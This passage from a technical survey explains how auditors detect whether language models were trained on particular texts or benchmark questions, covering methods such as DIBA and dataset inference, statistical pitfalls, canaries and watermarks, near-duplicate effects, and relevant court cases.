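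Zhang and colleagues also ran Self-Critique on those four puzzle tests. It averaged 0.50, compared with the 0.66 that Tao and colleagues reported for the same pairings of model and puzzle. Zhang's group trained its own copies of the models and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the score because Self-Critique compares whole answers. The method still needs an independent replication.

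In both LaRA's and Min-kNN's experiments, the AUCs of two likelihood baselines, perplexity and Min-K%, add up to almost exactly 1 on most of the released models. Both scores use the same token probabilities, so their AUCs should fall on the same side of 0.5, and one of them probably has its sign reversed. If so, the likelihood of the model's own answers separates the groups about as well as Min-kNN on two models (0.72 against 0.75 and 0.76). That separation could again reflect easier questions.

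**DIBA.** Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare the trained model with its checkpoint from before RLVR. They sample eight answers from each and record both success rates. They also measure how far the token probabilities in the trained model's answers have moved from the checkpoint's. Each token contributes $r-\log r-1$, where *r* is the checkpoint's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 contributes 0.19, and an unchanged one contributes 0. A classifier trained on labelled questions combines these measures with two likelihood ratios.

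Members and non-members both came from the test portion of MATH, a large set of competition problems. After 60 passes, DIBA had AUCs from 0.71 to 0.84 across two model sizes and two RL algorithms. Using the loss on the reference answer gave AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58, and subtracting the old model's loss did not help. This agrees with Dai's result and extends it to much heavier training.

DIBA also detected 7% to 15% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With about 500 test questions in total, that rate allows no false positives, so the threshold depends on a single non-member.

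Detection depended heavily on whether the model had learned anything from a question:

| Success rate before and after RLVR | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Always correct both times | 0.49–0.55 |
| Never correct either time | 0.53–0.69 |
| Everything else | 0.77–0.94 |

The advantage formula predicts the result in the first row. DIBA's false positives were mostly easy questions that the model had become better at answering without training on them. A classifier fitted on one RL algorithm also transferred poorly to another. Detection may not always require as many as sixty passes, since DIBA reached AUCs of about 0.7 after two passes on instruction-following and tool-use data.

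*Leaky Students* (2026) also combines fresh samples with a reference model. Its aim is to detect records used in on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers.

### Auditing a benchmark that may have been in a prompt pool

The methods differ in what an auditor needs:

| Method | Access | Work per question | Known questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
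| Self-Critique | Probabilities of the few likeliest tokens | Two answers | Non-members, to set a threshold |
| Min-kNN Distance | Generated text | 32 answers | Non-members, to set a threshold |
| DIBA | Token probabilities from the model before and after RLVR; an answer checker | Eight answers from each model | Members and non-members |
| LaRA | Hidden states at every layer | Rewritten questions, each run through the model | Non-members, to standardise the features |

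If the checkpoint from before RLVR is available, comparing it with the final model is the best place to start, because the comparison removes fixed differences in difficulty. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Test the earlier checkpoint for SFT exposure, using the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later GRPO training weakened the evidence of SFT exposure that detectors rely on.
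2. Collect new questions of the same kind. Match them to the benchmark questions by the earlier checkpoint's success rate over 32 attempts, and set aside those it always solves. Don't select on the final model's results, since training may have affected them.
3. Sample 32 answers per question from both models. Measure the changes in accuracy and Min-kNN Distance and the divergence that DIBA uses, then compare the average changes for benchmark and new questions.
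4. Run RLVR on a copy of the earlier checkpoint, with a random half of the new questions in the pool and a realistic number of passes. This shows whether the measures can detect exposure at that level.
5. Use the same copy to test LaRA or a probe on hidden states. Run either one on the earlier checkpoint too, where its AUC should be 0.5.

The copy also controls for exposure in pre-training. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models by RLVR on facts without personal information, and the models then revealed more of the email addresses they had memorised earlier. RL might likewise raise a model's score more on a benchmark it saw in pre-training than on new questions, even if the benchmark was never in the RL pool. Since the auditor keeps the benchmark out of the copy's RL training, any extra improvement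 in the copy must have a cause other than exposure during RL.

The comparison needs far more questions than a single year of AIME provides. With 64 questions in each group, Dai's interval for the accuracy gap extended about 0.075 either way, and halving that would take about 256 in each. The result would still apply only to the benchmark as a whole, not to any one question. A null result also cannot rule out that the model had seen questions it had already mastered.

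Exposure to benchmark questions during RLVR does not always inflate a score. Wang and colleagues added half the questions from six benchmarks to a short GRPO run that followed clean SFT. A Qwen model's average accuracy was 39.7% with those questions and 40.5% without them, while a Llama model's was 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. Maintainers who mainly want to know whether a score is inflated can check this more directly by measuring the model's accuracy on the matched new questions.

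## Checking a result and deciding about a text

A high AUC shows that two groups of texts score differently on a model, but not that training caused the difference. An auditor can test for other causes with six checks, listed roughly in order of effort. The last two affect how the auditor divides the texts, so they need planning before fitting starts.

1. Shuffle the labels across all the texts, refit the probe and score the test part against its new labels. Over many shuffles the AUC should average 0.5, and a higher average exposes a leak between fitting and test texts. Shuffle whole documents, not passages. If one article has passages on both sides, the shuffle reveals the leak only when they all keep the same label.
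2. Fit a blind baseline on the same texts, divided in the same way. It exposes differences in date, subject or style. Dai and colleagues count a probe as informative only if it beats this baseline and falls to chance on shuffled labels. That rule is still lenient, because hidden states represent a text's content better than word counts do.
3. Fit the same probe on a comparable model that trained on neither group. An AUC well above 0.5 exposes a difference in content or format that the blind baseline missed, or a fault in the way the pipeline handles the two groups.
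4. Leave one kind of text out of the fitting and test on it. A sharp drop exposes a probe that relies on features of particular sources. Passing proves less, because a cue such as date can carry over from one source to another.
5. Keep near-duplicates on one side of the split, including revisions, syndicated copies and passages from the same document. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising documents. NART, for example, cuts each text into segments, so the split has to be by text.
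6. Choose the layer and all other settings on texts that play no part in the final test. If the AUC then drops, the earlier figure was partly luck.

Banaei and colleagues give an example of the third check. In one of their groups, the inserted papers came from LaTeX source files and the held-out papers from PDFs. The comparison run, which had trained on neither, separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored both sets of papers in the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF.

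An auditor without a model that was never trained on the texts can replace the supposed members with texts of the same age that the audited model is known not to have seen. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's older articles with Wikipedia text from the held-out part of the Pile and ran Min-K% on Pythia. The AUC was about 0.7, as it had been with the original articles, although Pythia had trained on neither the replacements nor WikiMIA's newer articles.

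### The best of 36 layers

Suppose an auditor tests a probe at each of 36 layers on 200 members and 200 non-members, and the model carries no trace of membership. The AUC at any one layer has a standard error of 0.029. If the layers' AUCs are independent and normally distributed, the largest lies on average 2.12 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would have an average AUC of 0.5 + 2.12 × 0.029, or about 0.56. A layer chosen in advance would exceed an AUC of 0.548 by chance 5% of the time, but at least one of the 36 layers would exceed it 84% of the time. The threshold would have to be about 0.586 for the best layer to exceed it only 5% of the time.

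Real layers are correlated because each adds to the vector it receives, and this lowers the highest AUC expected by chance. If the 36 layers varied like six independent ones, it would average about 0.54. The auditor can account for the correlation without guessing it. Using probes already fitted on other texts, she can shuffle the test labels, recompute the AUC at every layer and record the highest. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best layer's AUC gets by chance.

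Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues reported the best layer after averaging three runs, with 200 test texts per group on most sets. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the AUC falls to 0.017, and the best of 36 independent layers would have an average AUC of about 0.535 by chance. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, and its AUCs on loosely filtered MIMIR text were mostly between 0.57 and 0.60. Choosing the best layer could therefore explain up to half of the excess over 0.5 for an AUC of 0.57, and up to about a third for an AUC of 0.60. They describe only a two-way split, so they may also have used the test texts to decide when to stop fitting.

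### What a flag means for one text

Even an honest detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. If a share π of the disputed texts are members, the proportion of flagged texts that are members, called precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 texts, 50 of them members, at a 1% false-positive rate. The first row takes NART's reported rate on the Pile at face value. The second uses the rate Banaei and colleagues measured for texts inserted once, with the comparison run as the reference.

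| Detector | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR 18.8% | 9.4 | 9.5 | 50% |
| TPR 3.8% | 1.9 | 9.5 | 17% |
| TPR 100% | 50 | 9.5 | 84% |

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the first row that ratio is 18.8, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into roughly even odds. At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector can multiply the odds by more than 100, so a serious accusation usually needs a lower rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs to test about 3,000 non-members and find no false positives.

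The starting odds that a model has seen a text come from evidence outside the model. Records showing that its developer downloaded a collection containing a novel may well be stronger evidence than the result of any published detector.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping false identifications to about 5% of the total. When they compared average token probabilities with those of the comparison run, they could identify none, even when half the candidates were members. After they standardised each document's score by its own token-level noise, they could identify about 54 of 4,832 members, but they also mislabelled three non-members as members. When only 5% of the candidates were members, they could identify essentially none.

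Detection rates varied widely by document type. With a separate threshold for each source, the simpler score caught 52% of StackExchange posts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. An auditor may therefore be able to decide about single texts if they are short, formulaic posts, but this requires an almost perfect reference model and non-members from the same source, and few auditors have either.

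### Combining many weak scores

A score that is nearly useless for one text can be informative about a collection. Assume that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUC then fixes the distance *d* between the two averages, in standard deviations, and that distance gives the number of texts *n* needed in each group:

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),\qquad n=\frac{2(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}.$$

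Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For 1% false alarms, $z_\alpha$ is 2.326, and for a 95% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\beta$ is 1.645. An AUC of 0.57 gives *d* = 0.249, so *n* is 2 × 3.971² / 0.249², or about 500.

| AUC for one text | Texts needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 6,300 |
| 0.55 | 1,000 |
| 0.57 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 250 |
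| 0.70 | 60 |

These numbers are probably optimistic. Under the same assumptions, comparing the average score of ten members with that of ten non-members would raise an AUC of 0.767 to 0.989. Banaei and colleagues measured 0.949, which implies that they needed about twice as many texts as the formula suggests.

Matching texts in pairs reduces the number of texts needed. In the experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false-alarm rate. With an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, which is closer to what an outside auditor has, the test needed 87 pairs. Under the stricter standard used in the table, these numbers would rise to roughly 30 and 220 pairs, respectively. The approach should also work on a finished chat model, because 89% of the average effect remained after the official post-training, which included SFT and RLVR.

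Passages from one book don't count as separate texts, because they share an author, a style and a history on the web. An author can't get the benefit of 500 texts by cutting one novel into 500 pieces. In the same study, scoring 4,096 tokens of a paper instead of 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, but scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003. After 4,096 tokens, differences between documents mattered more than noise between tokens.

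Using more texts also makes a biased comparison more convincing. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had seen other arXiv papers, and averaging didn't remove the effect of that exposure.

### Dataset inference

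Maini and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called dataset inference. A claimant supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a private comparison set of the same kind. A neutral arbiter with access to the model's loss then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each set at random into parts A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text, including loss, Min-K%, zlib and comparisons with altered copies.
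3. Use part A to fit a linear model that separates suspect texts from comparison texts. This gives more weight to the scores that work for this kind of text.
4. Apply the fitted model to part B and use a t-test to check whether the two groups' averages differ in the direction that training predicts.

The linear model is useful because no single score worked on every part of the Pile. For example, comparing a text with versions in which synonyms replace some of the words worked well on philosophy papers but had an AUC below 0.5 on biomedical abstracts.

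The group repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and combined the p-values by

$$p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

With 1,000 examples per set, the combined p-value for Pythia-12B was below 0.1 on all 20 parts of the Pile. About 100 examples were enough for more than half of the parts. Comparing two halves of the held-out data produced no false positives. The threshold of 0.1 is strict for a combined p-value, since ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40 and ten of 0.01 combine to 0.096.

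Both halves of the false-positive test came from held-out text, so the test could not detect differences between the training and held-out portions, such as the uneven deduplication described earlier. Running the whole procedure on a model that had not trained on the Pile would have checked for such differences.

The claimant's harder problem is finding a comparison set that comes from the same distribution as the suspect set and that the developer has never had access to. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts. Later methods work without the model's probabilities but still need suitable data. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect set and measures how much its output changes. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only generated text, but it fails if the developer trained on less than half of the set.

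### Can a score prove that a model trained on a text?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks cannot prove a large commercial model was trained on a particular text. To accuse a developer, a claimant must show that the score would be unlikely if the developer had left the text out. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the share of models, trained in the same way but without the text, for which the test would still flag it. Outsiders can't train those models to measure this rate, because they don't know the full data or the procedure and couldn't afford the training.

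Testing one model on many other unseen texts does not measure how often the test would wrongly flag the disputed text. In the group's example, a model trained without the disputed text has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on chance in training. The loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 therefore produces no false positives on the other texts, but it wrongly flags the disputed text half the time.

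This objection loses its force if someone drew the disputed text at random from the comparison texts. The unusual text is then unlikely to be the one drawn, and the rate across texts is the right one. The argument therefore turns on whether a claimant can find comparison texts that were just as likely to have been the disputed one. Zhang and colleagues reject three ways of doing so:

- Texts published after the model's cutoff differ in date and subject.
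- Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they help only claimants who published at that time. The stated cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier.
- Unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and a developer removed every excerpt of her books from its data. The model would still find "Harry Potter" more likely than a rejected name, because it had read reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

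The last point is a direct objection to Maini's proposal. The objection matters less for an obscure novel than for a famous one, but an author can't easily measure how much less.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a randomly chosen planted string, or canary. A publisher draws a meaningless code from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidates and hides it in an article. Later, the publisher ranks all the candidates by the model's loss. If the model never saw the code, every candidate was equally likely to be the one drawn, so

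$$\Pr(\text{drawn code ranks in the top }k)\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If a model never saw the planted string, the string has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of 1,000 candidates. This limits false alarms, but the test can still miss a text that was used, because the developer may strip hidden text before training or one exposure may leave too weak a trace. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 in favour of training, which multiplies the starting odds by 73, but only in simulations where 10% of the data contained planted strings.

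Another accepted method is watermarking, which means wording the published text so that it slightly favours a secret, random set of words. Researchers then check whether the model's output shows the same preference. They have detected this preference with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. That is a realistic share of a fine-tuning set, but far more than one author contributes to pre-training. Neither method helps with a book already in print.

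Verbatim extraction can give strong evidence that a model has seen a text. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long, distinctive passage from the text, coincidence is implausible. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) first validates extraction on models with known training data, then treats it as evidence of membership for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models whose training data is undisclosed. It argues that requiring membership to be known in advance would leave nothing to infer. It also requires negative controls, which are texts the model can't have seen.

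An auditor can approximate a model that never saw the text if the audited model is small and its training recipe is published. In the OLMo experiment, a run that used the same official data in a different random order recovered 92% of the exact comparison run's advantage over chance. This partly answers the claim that nobody can train a model that hasn't seen the text, but it doesn't help with a commercial model whose recipe and data are secret.

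### Copies of the text in the training data

Near-copies of a text weaken even evidence based on retrained models. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles many times, varying whether the data contained an article, a near-copy of it, both or neither. They set the LiRA attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of articles as training data when neither was present. When only a near-copy was present, the attack wrongly flagged 99.7% of the articles.

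If a tenth of the disputed texts have such a copy in the training data, the real false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Even after removing close duplicates and retraining, less similar copies still caused false flags in more than 90% of cases. Paraphrases with little shared wording caused them in 10% of cases, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The group concludes that a positive result can be evidence that the model saw something from a family of similar texts, but not that it saw the exact text. Extraction has the same limit, since a model can reproduce a passage it learned from a copy.

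*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) pointed out that a developer could challenge an auditor's method in court by showing the judge how often it wrongly flags texts similar to those in the training data. A benchmark maintainer may only need to know that the model saw a near-copy, but an author would still not know whether the developer copied her book or collected someone else's quotations from it.

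### What courts have considered

In 2025 and 2026, no court or regulator appears to have accepted or rejected a membership-inference score as proof that a model was trained on a text. Courts have instead looked at training data, companies' disclosures and model outputs.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the judge could examine the training material directly. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, he compared 2,830 training questions with Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points and found strong circumstantial evidence of copying for 2,243 of the summaries. Proving that a model was trained on a text does not guarantee that a claimant wins. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court held that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. The paper also questions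 whether current detectors are suitable for court, partly because a developer could paraphrase texts before training on them.

Company disclosures can be incomplete. In a case against Meta, plaintiffs pointed out that the company had listed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge called that number "rather fanciful", Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

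A Munich court came closest to accepting technical evidence from a model, in the music rights society GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that the court treated one matching output per song as sufficient once it had ruled out chance and leading prompts. It declined to order an expert opinion because Suno had not addressed the studies in evidence or offered another explanation. Matching outputs are extraction evidence, which Zhang and colleagues also accept.

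In August 2026, authors in a California case were defending an expert's opinion that a model memorises their works and styles (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). More than 100 suits against makers of generative AI are pending, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. A membership score is evidence of whether the developer trained on a work, but it does not show how easily the work can be extracted.

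### Wording a finding

Benchmark maintainers can build the random draw into their work by writing more questions than they need and publishing a random half. An invented finding for such a benchmark might read:

> The auditors tested version 2.1 of Model M for exposure to the 700 published questions of Benchmark B. Before publication, the maintainers drew these questions at random from 1,400 and kept the rest private. The auditors used 200 questions from each group to fit the detector and choose its layer, then scored the other 500 from each group once. Published questions scored higher than private ones (AUC 0.57, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.61). Fewer than 1 in 10,000 random reassignments of the questions to the two groups produced a difference this large. On the same split, the AUC was 0.51 for a text-only classifier and 0.49 for the same detector refitted on a model released before publication.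 The auditors conclude that Model M trained on some of the published questions, on close copies of them or on material derived from them. The test does not show which questions were involved or whether the exposure raised the model's benchmark score.

For a single novel, the finding will usually have to be weaker:

> The test does not establish whether Model M trained on this novel. The novel scored above a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of comparable unseen books and correctly flagged 19% of books known to be in the training data. If one in 20 disputed books were in the training data, about half of the flagged books would be flagged wrongly. A score below the threshold would not have ruled out training on the novel either, because the detector misses about four in five of the books that were in the training data.
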